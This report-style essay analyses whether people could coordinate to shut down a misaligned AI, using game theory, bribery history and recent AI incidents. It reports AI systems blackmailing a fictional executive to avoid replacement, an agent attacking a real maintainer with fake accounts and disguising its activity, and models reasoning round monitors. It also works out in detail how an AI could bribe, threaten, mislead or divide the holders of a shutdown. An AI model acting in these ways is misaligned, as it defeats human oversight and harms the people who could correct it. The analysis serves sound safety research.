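Whether this would work depends on conditions that may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a similar world, in which countries develop AI slowly because each threatens to sabotage the others. It argues that this arrangement would be stable only if states could see into each other's projects and easily disrupt them. Both are likely while the most advanced training needs many thousands of specialised chips, but that could change. Security would also have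 to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the AI, yet weak enough for foreign governments to get in.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, but they rate both as low under an internationally coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. They also point out that a state that sabotages an AI may face retaliation, even though it loses little from the loss of the AI itself.

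That burden brings back the volunteer's dilemma, since a state would prefer one of its allies to carry out the attack. Sabotage also works best against a project in a known data centre and offers much less protection against an AI that has already escaped. Fear of sabotage might also lead a government to hide that it was losing control of an AI.

### The RAND exercise

Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which Smith and colleagues ran over two months starting in spring 2025, faced an escaped AI. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former members of the US government, including seven at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts. Each session lasted two hours.

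Their story began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own, which had spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories.

In all four runs, participants started by arguing about who had launched the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses.

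| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

Misidentifying the attacker would have been harmful. If China was behind the attack, cooperating with it would give an enemy time and information. If an AI was responsible, mobilising against China would alienate the country whose help the United States needed most. In terms of the threshold, B was large for every decisive response, so participants wanted d to be high before choosing one.

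Participants suggested some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, including isolating data centres that might have been compromised, strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Fear of further attacks also made participants more willing to take disruptive preventive action, as the threshold predicts when waiting becomes more harmful.

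They were much less sure they could carry out a larger shutdown. They rated the government's ability to shut down robots and other computer-controlled machinery as poor, and expected to need help from the companies that make and run it, some of them abroad. They did not know what the emergency measures would do to the economy and asked for estimates, so they were uncertain about C as well as d. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, which would be another cost of turning the country's attention to an AI.

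The exercise is better evidence about what officials would want to know than about whether they would act, because no player risked losing an election or starting a real war. The designers also left the attacker's identity open at the start, so some argument about it was inevitable. But the same uncertainty could easily arise in a real attack, as it did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

Participants in every run wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up before a crisis so that both sides would be used to it. On 25 September 2026, the United States announced a similar channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could make cooperation less risky by helping each government convince the other that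 it had not launched an attack, but it would not by itself make either government willing to shut anything down.

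## What it costs to divide a few actors or many

A misaligned AI could escape a shutdown without overpowering the people able to carry it out if it kept them from acting together. In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) argue that the maxim covers several tactics that work in different ways. They study games in which people do best by cooperating, but each is tempted by a safer option or a quick gain, and add a third party that would suffer from their cooperation and can disrupt their communication, bribe them or penalise them. An AI facing a shutdown would be in the third party's position. The paper's applications include labour law, imperialism and antitrust.

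### Two games of trust

One of the games is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both would prefer the stag, but each risks waiting for it while the other goes after a hare.

A shutdown that requires two holders to act has the same structure. Suppose each gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 2 by acting. If both act, each ends up 8 ahead, but a holder who acts alone loses 2. If a is the chance that the other will act, acting is worth 10a − 2, so a holder should act when a is above 0.2. An adversary could cut off communication between the holders so that neither can reassure the other, pay one of them to stay out, or threaten whoever acts. A threat that increases the loss from acting by 4 raises the threshold for a from 0.2 to 0.6, and the adversary never has to carry it out if neither holder acts.

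The other game is a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat with no fixed end. Suppose two developers earn 3 a year each if both hold back from building a dangerous system and 1 each if both race to build it. One that races while the other holds back earns 5 that year. Each warns that it will race forever if the other ever does. A developer that races first gains 2 that year but loses 2 in every later year, so it gains nothing overall as long as the game has at least a 50% chance of continuing from each year to the next.

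A third party can upset this balance by bribing developers to cheat or by hiding their cheating. A bribe of 1 for cheating raises the required chance from 50% to 60%. Hiding the cheating for one extra year raises it to about 71%, so interfering with what developers know about each other can do more damage than a modest bribe. Even when nobody hides anything, repetition may not protect people from someone determined to divide them. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) analysed leaders who take from some people and share the proceeds with others to buy their support, and showed that repeated interaction can have limited effect in deterring them.

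### Votes that cost almost nothing

Bribes are often surprisingly small. In the 1790s, several members of Georgia's legislature took about $1,000 each to sell 35 million acres of state land for far less than it was worth. All but two of those involved lost their seats at the next election. In *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994) tried to explain why legislators would sell a favour for less than they lose by granting it.

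In one example, five legislators vote on a statute that is worth 14 to a lobbyist. It needs three votes to pass. If it passes, voters punish the whole legislature, so every member loses 10 however he voted. If it fails, each member who voted for it loses 5.

If all five members expect each other to refuse, the lobbyist has to pay three of them 5 each. The total of 15 is more than the statute is worth to him, so the statute fails. If they all expect each other to accept, each will lose 10 however they vote, so each will vote yes for a trivial sum. The statute then passes for almost nothing, although the members lose 50 between them. An autocrat who bore the whole loss would refuse any payment below 50.

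If the statute were worth 80 to the lobbyist, he could easily afford the 15. Members could then no longer rely on each other to refuse, and the only stable outcome would be for the statute to pass. The lobbyist's ability to pay the 15 would be enough to secure this, so he would again spend almost nothing.

Rasmusen and Ramseyer go further and claim that a lobbyist who approaches members publicly, one at a time, can succeed for free even if he could afford to bribe only half the members he needs. This seems too strong, because their proof has a member with the deciding vote accept a bribe of 5, although in their example she would lose 10 if the statute passed.

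The same reasoning explains how a dictator can survive when all his generals want him gone. A general who moves against him alone loses his privileges, and perhaps his life, and the dictator stays in power. If the generals can't easily talk to each other and expect the dictator to stay, he can keep them obedient while giving them little in return. An AI that seemed certain to win could keep a group of human officials from resisting in the same way, provided that no single official could stop it.

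Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that an outsider can control a committee at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from the rest. It promises each member who votes as asked a large sum if that vote is decisive and a trivial sum if it isn't. Everyone then votes as asked, so no single vote is decisive and the outsider never pays the large sum. Control stops being free if members can make agreements among themselves, if each member answers personally for voting the wrong way, or if the outsider can't tie its payments closely enough to how members voted.

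### Settling with plaintiffs one at a time

An outsider can divide people cheaply even when they aren't voting. Spier and Che, in *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, found that when a lawsuit has fixed costs, a defendant facing several plaintiffs can settle all their claims for less than the claims are jointly worth.

Suppose two people each have a claim of 100 against the same company, and suing costs 60 in total whether one of them sues or both do. If both sue, they are left with 140, or 70 each. The company offers the first plaintiff 70 and the second 40. The first accepts because she can't do better in court. The second would then have to pay the whole 60, which would leave him with 40, so he accepts too. The company has paid 110 for claims worth 140 after legal costs. With three plaintiffs, it could pay 80, 70 and 40 for claims worth 240 after legal costs, and the shortfall would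 grow from 30 to 50.

Spier and Che find that the problem is worse with more plaintiffs, and worse still when the defendant makes its offers in sequence. Plaintiffs can protect themselves by paying each other, by voting on settlements, or by promising to reject offers that favour some of them. Companies that expected to share the legal bills for shutting down an AI would be vulnerable in the same way, because each company that dropped out would leave the others with more to pay.

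### The price of blocking a shutdown

An example invented for this report shows how the price of preventing a shutdown depends on the number of holders who must act. Each holder again gains 10 if the AI is stopped (V) and loses 2 by acting (C). A pivotal holder is 8 better off if she acts, so she would want to be paid at least 8 to stand aside.

The adversary has to leave fewer than r holders willing to act. If there are m holders in total, it must therefore neutralise

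m − r + 1

of them. At 8 each, the prices are as follows.

| Holders (m) | Who must act (r) | Holders to neutralise | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

Blocking five holders who can each act alone takes five times the resources needed to block one. But if all five must act, stopping one is enough, and the same would be true of a hundred. Being few is therefore not enough to make holders easy targets. A small group is easy to block if it has only one member or if it needs nearly all its members to act.

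The price also depends little on what the shutdown is worth to everyone else. If stopping the AI would be worth 1,000 to humanity, a holder who considers only her own gains and losses still sells for 8. Where all five holders are needed, the other four lose 8 each when one sells, so if they found out about the bribe, they could offer her up to 32 to change her mind. The rest of humanity could offer far more, but it is a latent group and would need somebody to collect the money.

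### How beliefs lower the price

A holder asks for 8 to stand aside only if she is certain that the outcome depends on her. If she thinks the chance of that is q, acting is worth 10q − 2 to her, so she will stand aside for that amount. She asks for 3 if q is a half, and for nothing if q is a fifth or less.

If r is 2 or more, an adversary would want each holder to expect the shutdown to fail. When three of five must act, a holder who believes that three of the others have already given up sees no point in trying. If all five believe this, they all stand aside, and the price drops from 24 to nothing. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* cites testimony suggesting that the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa used a similar tactic, trying to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury.

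If any one holder can stop the AI, the same story would backfire. A holder who thinks everyone else has sold out will think that only she can still act, and her price goes back up to 8. The adversary would instead want her to believe that somebody else is about to act, which is the volunteer's dilemma again. If all five holders believe this, they all wait and the AI pays nothing. But they may discover their mistake as soon as they talk to each other or notice that the AI is still running.

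Dal Bó's conditional payments also work much better when r is above 1. Suppose three of five holders must act for a shutdown to succeed, and the AI promises each holder who stands aside 9 if her choice is decisive and 0.01 if it isn't. Her choice is decisive only when exactly two others act, and then she gets 9 by standing aside but only 8 by acting. Otherwise the shutdown succeeds or fails whatever she does, and she still gets 0.01 for standing aside. Standing aside is therefore always better for every holder, so nobody acts. No single holder could then have changed the result, so the AI pays each of them 0.01, or 0.05 in total, instead of 24.

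The same offer saves the AI nothing when one holder is enough to stop it. If all five stand aside, any one of them could have stopped the AI alone, so it owes each of them 9. In this example, only an arrangement in which several people can each act alone stays expensive to block after the AI has tried both conditional payments and claims about who has sold out. Its weakness is that each person might wait for someone else to act.

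Large groups are not necessarily harder to divide than small ones, though the rival claim requires them to be. Rasmusen and Ramseyer conclude that larger legislatures attract smaller bribes, because each member's vote matters less. If a million people must all clean their computers, the AI doesn't need to bribe any of them, since some will neglect to do it anyway. A large group is expensive to divide only if it can succeed despite losing most of its members.

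Larger numbers make secrecy harder. If each holder the AI approaches has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three holders, 23% with five, and over 99% with a hundred. An AI that can spread doubt without contacting anyone directly avoids this risk.

Holders can also raise the price of bribing them. If five holders who must all act agree to share any payment equally, a bribe of 8 to one of them leaves her with 1.6. The AI would have to pay 40 to leave her with 8. Authorities can also encourage people to report bribes, as they do with cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly fix prices. Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera* studies programmes that reduce penalties for cartel members who report themselves. In his ideal version, the first to come forward receives the fines that the others pay, which gives every member a reason to distrust the rest. A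 similar reward could make holders who had taken an AI's money wary of each other.

An organisation could also make bribers unsure what they are buying. In *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026) propose a mechanism resembling poker, in which private information stops people from reaching a corrupt agreement. To protect a shutdown system, an organisation might issue several keys, only some of which work, and tell each holder privately whether hers does. Holders of useless keys would be most eager to sell, so an AI offering bribes would mostly attract people who couldn't have stopped it.

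### Holders who would never sell

Few people would knowingly help an AI destroy or enslave humanity, whatever it paid them. A holder who understood the danger would count her own life and her children's lives as part of V, and money would be useless to her if she expected to die, so there may be no sum she would accept.

This is a serious objection to the low prices in the example, but it applies much more strongly to some groups than others. Suppose 1 person in 100 would sell anyway, out of greed, despair or a belief that AI should replace us. If ten holders must all act, there is about a 10% chance that at least one would sell, and with a hundred holders the chance is 63%. If any one of the ten can act alone, all ten would have to be willing to sell, which is practically impossible unless someone chose them for it.

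The objection also assumes that the holder knows how much she gives up by standing aside. If she stands to gain 1,000 from stopping a dangerous AI but thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is dangerous, her expected gain is 10. After subtracting the cost of acting, she will stand aside for 8, just like a holder who is certain of the danger but has only 10 at stake. If the AI can persuade her that the chance is 0.1%, her expected gain falls to 1, which is less than the cost of acting, and she will stand aside for free. Creating doubt would usually serve an AI better than offering bribes, because it also works on people who would refuse a bribe.

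A holder has to concede even less to delay a shutdown. She only has to decide that it can wait until a committee has met or another test has finished, not that the AI should survive. An honest and careful official might agree to that several times in a row. If the AI can copy itself in the meantime, a short delay may be as good for it as a refusal.

A threat works by raising C, the holder's cost of acting. If she expects to gain 10 and C is 2, a believable threat to do her 9 worth of harm is enough to stop her. The AI spends little on a successful threat but has to pay for every successful bribe. However, a threat also shows that the AI is dangerous. A holder who had put the danger at 1% would probably raise her estimate if the AI threatened someone's family.

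The AI could offer safety instead of money, perhaps by promising to spare a holder's family or country. That would reduce what she personally gains from a shutdown without helping anyone else. Governments could be especially vulnerable, since many already put their own citizens first. But the holder would have to trust the AI to keep its word after it no longer needed her.

Rulers have had the same difficulty. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, modelled leaders who compete for power by promising to reward their supporters but are tempted not to pay once they have won. He found that absolute leaders, who answer to no third party, can credibly recruit only limited support. An AI that had escaped all human control would be an extreme case, because no court could enforce its promises. Immediate payments would be more persuasive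 than any promised share of its future power.

If a holder can't be persuaded or frightened, the AI might try to replace her. It could get her dismissed, discredit her with false accusations, or help a more compliant colleague get her job. Her refusal to sell would then protect nobody. Replacement takes time and may attract attention, so it would suit an AI that prepares long before anyone tries to shut it down.

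### What Montesinos paid in Peru

Peru has unusually detailed records of what it costs to neutralise people one at a time. Vladimiro Montesinos, its secret-police chief in the 1990s, ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed politicians, judges and the owners of newspapers and television channels, demanded receipts, and filmed the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the prices he paid between 1998 and 2000.

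The formula m − r + 1 fits how many actors Montesinos had to win over quite well. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000. The 69 opposition members could deny it a majority if 60 of them held together, so Montesinos had to win over 10. The Supreme Court decided cases by majority, so he needed three of its five judges. He needed every widely watched television channel, because any one of them could have exposed him to the whole country.

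| | Politicians | Judges | Television channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number he needed | 10 of 69 in the opposition | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court | All the widely watched ones |
| Typical monthly payment | $5,000 to $20,000 | $5,000 to $10,000 in the higher courts | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest |
| Monthly total | Under $300,000 | About $250,000 | Over $3 million |

McMillan and Zoido conclude that a typical television owner received about 100 times as much as a politician. They attribute this partly to bargaining power, since Montesinos could replace a greedy politician with a cheaper one but needed every main channel. He also paid 12 members of Congress to change parties when he needed only 10, so that no single defector could undo his majority. Five others stayed in their own parties as informants.

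The pivotality argument predicts this pattern, but the records are not a clean test of it. Television owners were richer than judges, so small bribes may not have interested them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the channels were heavily in debt and might have welcomed the money. They also argue that television mattered more to Montesinos, because citizens who learned of his crimes from a broadcast would know that others had learned of them too. The owners were pivotal, wealthy and important to him, and prices alone can't separate these effects. The total for judges is also partly guesswork, because some payments to them are missing from the records.

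Most of the politicians received more than their official pay, whereas in the simplest models they sell for nothing. One congresswoman held out for three weeks and got $50,000 a month. As Dal Bó's analysis would suggest, the personal risk of taking a bribe may have kept the price well above zero, but skill at haggling clearly mattered too.

Some people turned Montesinos down. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had declined $19 million to let the government veto his news programmes. The government stripped him of his citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a television channel, and a friendly judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Protests followed in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned the treatment of the press. The government could replace someone who refused a bribe, but doing so was much more conspicuous than bribery.

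Replacing judges was easier. By 1997 nearly three-quarters of them were "provisional", so the government could dismiss them, and in the lower courts Montesinos could steer sensitive cases to judges he trusted. He also used favours and blackmail. One channel owner dropped a popular commentator in return for business help and favourable treatment in court. Montesinos preferred to pay in monthly instalments, which gave people a reason to stay loyal, and his videotapes could ruin anyone who turned against him. He needed such arrangements because no court would enforce his contracts, and an AI would have the same problem.

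The network was hard to hide as well as expensive to run. It included more than 1,400 people, and in September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos bribing another congressman to change sides. Channel N, a cable outlet and the only television channel Montesinos had not bribed, showed the tape repeatedly. He may have thought the channel harmless because it had only tens of thousands of viewers, or its owners may have valued their reputation too highly to sell. The channels he had bribed then showed the tape too, despite his threats. They had probably realised that too many people knew about it for their silence to protect him, and the government soon collapsed.

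## Evidence that AI systems can sway the people in charge

Montesinos knew which politicians and judges he needed, and he had money and a police force to win them over. A misaligned AI would also have to find the people able to stop it and persuade or frighten them. Experiments show that AI systems are already very good at persuading people in conversation. There is much less evidence that they can make real people give in to pressure, and there is no publicly documented case of an AI turning several people against each other when those people could have stopped it.

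### Persuasion in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly assigned partner, and rated it again. The partner, either an AI or a human, tried to change the participant's mind, and the researchers did not tell participants which they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

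The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of human persuaders did worse.

| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
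| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back to practise against the AI and study what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. These limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

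In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

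### From survey participants to officials and engineers

The participants had little at stake. After talking to a stranger, they gave an opinion that committed them to nothing or to a few pence. An engineer deciding whether to switch off a system would have records to check, training in what to look for and colleagues to ask. She would also know that the AI might have an interest in staying on.

Training probably helps, but perhaps not much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But someone well informed about a policy can't check most of what she hears during a 14-minute chat, whereas an engineer may be able to compare an AI's claims with its activity logs.

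Participants in the experiments could not discuss the matter with a colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. A sceptical colleague might therefore undo much of the AI's influence, though one who had talked to the same AI might reinforce it.

Time helps a holder only if the decision can wait. In an earlier example, a holder acted if she thought the probability of danger was above 12.5%. Suppose she puts it at 20%, and a conversation with the AI lowers her estimate by 13 points, to 7%. She will leave the system running. Months later her estimate might be back to about 18%, but by then the AI has had months to copy itself. (An opinion score is not a probability, so the real change could be much smaller or larger.)

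The AI also has to reach the holder. Many communication systems check who is using them, and few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes arguing with an unknown chatbot. This is a much smaller obstacle for an AI that the holder consults at work every day than for an escaped AI writing to officials from outside.

### The maintainer who refused

An AI put pressure on a real person in July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking to measure the most the models could do.

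Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. The other was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

The most serious case lasted 34.5 hours. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by the intended methods and then wrongly treated a public software project as part of the simulated network. It submitted malicious code to the project, but needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept.

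The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* describes an agent that used fake accounts to try to change the mind of a project maintainer who had turned it down. The agent had already researched the people running the project. One fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing malicious, and another thanked the first for its independent review. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused again, and the agent ran out of time.

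This is the best evidence so far that an AI will look for the person whose approval it needs and try to manipulate them. The attempt failed, so it isn't evidence that such manipulation works, and we can't infer from one refusal how many maintainers would have refused. AISI found no resulting harm but thought that several cases had come close, because avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

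AISI and Anthropic both think the agent was trying to complete the task it had been given, not to save itself from a shutdown. In some runs, faulty instructions had led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Those instructions can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because it also happened in some runs where agents had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

Anthropic and AISI later replayed parts of the case in simulation to find out whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Infobae adds that placing a warning about harm to real people in the model's notes before the attack reduced this rate to 13%. Once the attack had begun,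 the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's replays, which started when the model was about to submit the code. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and it still attacked every time. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Yet when they asked it directly, it often said the attack would harm a real person.

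Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments, such as that the maintainer was simulated, always favoured carrying on. Such reasoning could mislead a person in charge even if the AI never speaks to her. If an agent's reasoning treats its victims as simulated, a monitor that relies on that reasoning may not detect a problem. They note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident for this reason.

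AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises, again with the filters off. The following figures show how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

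No real maintainers took part, so these rates show how willing the models were to attack, not how well they could manipulate people. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Astra's rate, on the other hand, may overstate its willingness to attack. In 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have thought that nobody could get hurt.

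### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic had tested threats a year earlier, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), but only against a fictional person. In the best-known scenario, a model managed a company's email. It learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down and replace it. Anthropic counted how often the model threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement.

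Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Unlike Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise, these models were trying to prevent their own replacement, so this scenario is closer to a shutdown.

The obvious criticism is that Anthropic contrived the situation. Anthropic conceded that the models had few other options, and that putting the secret and the threat so close together may have prompted them to connect the two. It also said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Because the executive was fictional, the tests can't show whether a real one would have given in, gone to the police or shut the model down sooner.

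In another version of the experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it blackmailed him only because it recognised the situation as fictional. But what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour, and some of the models may still have been playing along with an obvious story.

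Anthropic has since reported blackmail rates at or near zero for newer Claude models. Better training may explain much of that, but the test is now famous, and a model that recognises it can easily pass. The blackmail results are therefore much weaker evidence than the persuasion experiments. They show that some 2025 models would make a threat when a scenario pushed them towards it, but they don't show whether such threats work.

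### From one person to a group

In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of participants who at first opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI. Suppose five people have the power to shut down an AI, and it has the same 48% chance of swaying each of them, independently. It would have a 96% chance of swaying at least one, which is enough to block a shutdown that needs all five. If any of the five could shut it down alone, the AI would have to sway them all, and its chance of doing so would be about 2.5%.

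Real holders would probably be harder to convince. They would not be independent if they could talk to each other, because one who saw through the AI could warn the rest, and one who believed it could persuade them, perhaps more easily than the AI could.

To divide a group, an AI would have to do more than repeat a successful conversation with each member. It would have to work out who the holders are, how many of them must act and what each believes about the others. If it told each of two officials that the other had already refused to act, it would also have to keep them apart or make them distrust each other.

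Nobody has publicly documented an AI turning people against each other as a strategy of its own. Mythos 5 came closest, when it used fake accounts that pretended to agree with each other to pressure a single maintainer. It also contacted other people to try to get them or their AI tools to run its code, but it did not try to turn them against him. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the AI had only one executive to threaten, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, each participant talked to the AI alone.

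AI agents have been more successful at cooperating with each other. During AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents also shared messages before the intrusion at Hugging Face. This cooperation could help an AI approach many holders at once, but it isn't evidence that the AI could keep those holders from cooperating.

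The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that AI systems can't divide people, since these tests gave them little opportunity to try. An AI might not have to start the argument. In RAND's exercise, participants argued over whether China, terrorists or an AI was behind the attack without any AI encouraging them. An AI that gave each side a few plausible clues might keep such an argument going for days, and it would look like an honest disagreement to the people involved.

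## What the wider public can still do

If one operator can cut the power to a data centre, it doesn't matter how many other people free ride. But the operator also has to want to act. Anyone with that power, if left alone, counts only their own share of what humanity would gain, and other people can make that share larger or smaller. A government that expects to lose the next election if it ignores a dangerous AI has more reason to act than one that voters cannot remove.

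The wider public can influence the few decision-makers in three ways. Voters and customers can reward or punish them for a decision, staff can carry it out or refuse, and outsiders can check whether it has the promised effect.

### Voters and customers

In an earlier example, a holder gained 80 from a shutdown if the danger was real, lost 10 from any shutdown, and lost another 20 if the alarm was false. The holder acted if the probability of danger was above 0.3. If the holder is an official who would also lose 50 because voters punished her for ignoring a real danger, her threshold falls to 30/150, or 0.2. Customers may raise the threshold instead. If a system is so popular that she would lose 25 rather than 10 by switching it off, and voters would not punish her for inaction, her threshold is 45/100, or 0.45.

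Each voter can leave it to others to make the threat, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. Olson thought that even unselfish people would see no point in making a contribution too small to notice. He compared doing so to fighting a flood with a pail, and said most people would consider someone who tried that a crank rather than a saint.

Yet Americans did punish politicians over AI in the November 2026 midterm elections. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all of which Republicans had long held. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that well-funded groups campaigning for faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash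 Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, including an Ohio ban on building them.

Most of these voters were probably not thinking about a misaligned AI. In August, survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked 1,000 American adults about data centres in their own communities, and 65% were opposed. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. This opposition is consistent with Olson's theory, because noise and higher bills fall on a few neighbours who each have a lot to lose, whereas the danger from a misaligned AI is spread over everyone.

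Polls about AI itself also show strong support for caution. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin) cites findings that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. These answers are about safety rules, the pace of development and data centres, and someone who wants safety rules might still object if the government switched off a system she used every day at work.

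Even a large majority may not get what it wants. Wiblin points out that the president can veto any law, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

Elections are too slow for an emergency. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than a day, while Americans elect a new Congress every two years. Voters can help mainly by making politicians prepare in advance, for instance with rules that require companies to have a working off switch and to test it.

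### Holders are groups too

The members of a company or a government may want different things, even though it is convenient to talk about each as if it were one person. A chief executive might order a shutdown that her engineers think is a mistake, or forbid one they think is urgent.

Staff can stop a company's work more easily than they can keep it going. One engineer may be able to cut the power to an AI, but running and improving it still takes many people. If enough of them refused, the work would slow down even if nobody cut the power. They would face their own free-rider problem, though, because an engineer who resigns in protest loses her salary, while her colleagues keep theirs and share any benefit.

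Job applicants can put pressure on a company more easily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes an essay in which Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He claims that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. thezvi likes the idea but worries that recruits may name a practice to please Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of what applicants care about.

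Governments are divided as well. After the midterms, some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Such lobbying can delay work on AI safety even if none of the leaders oppose it.

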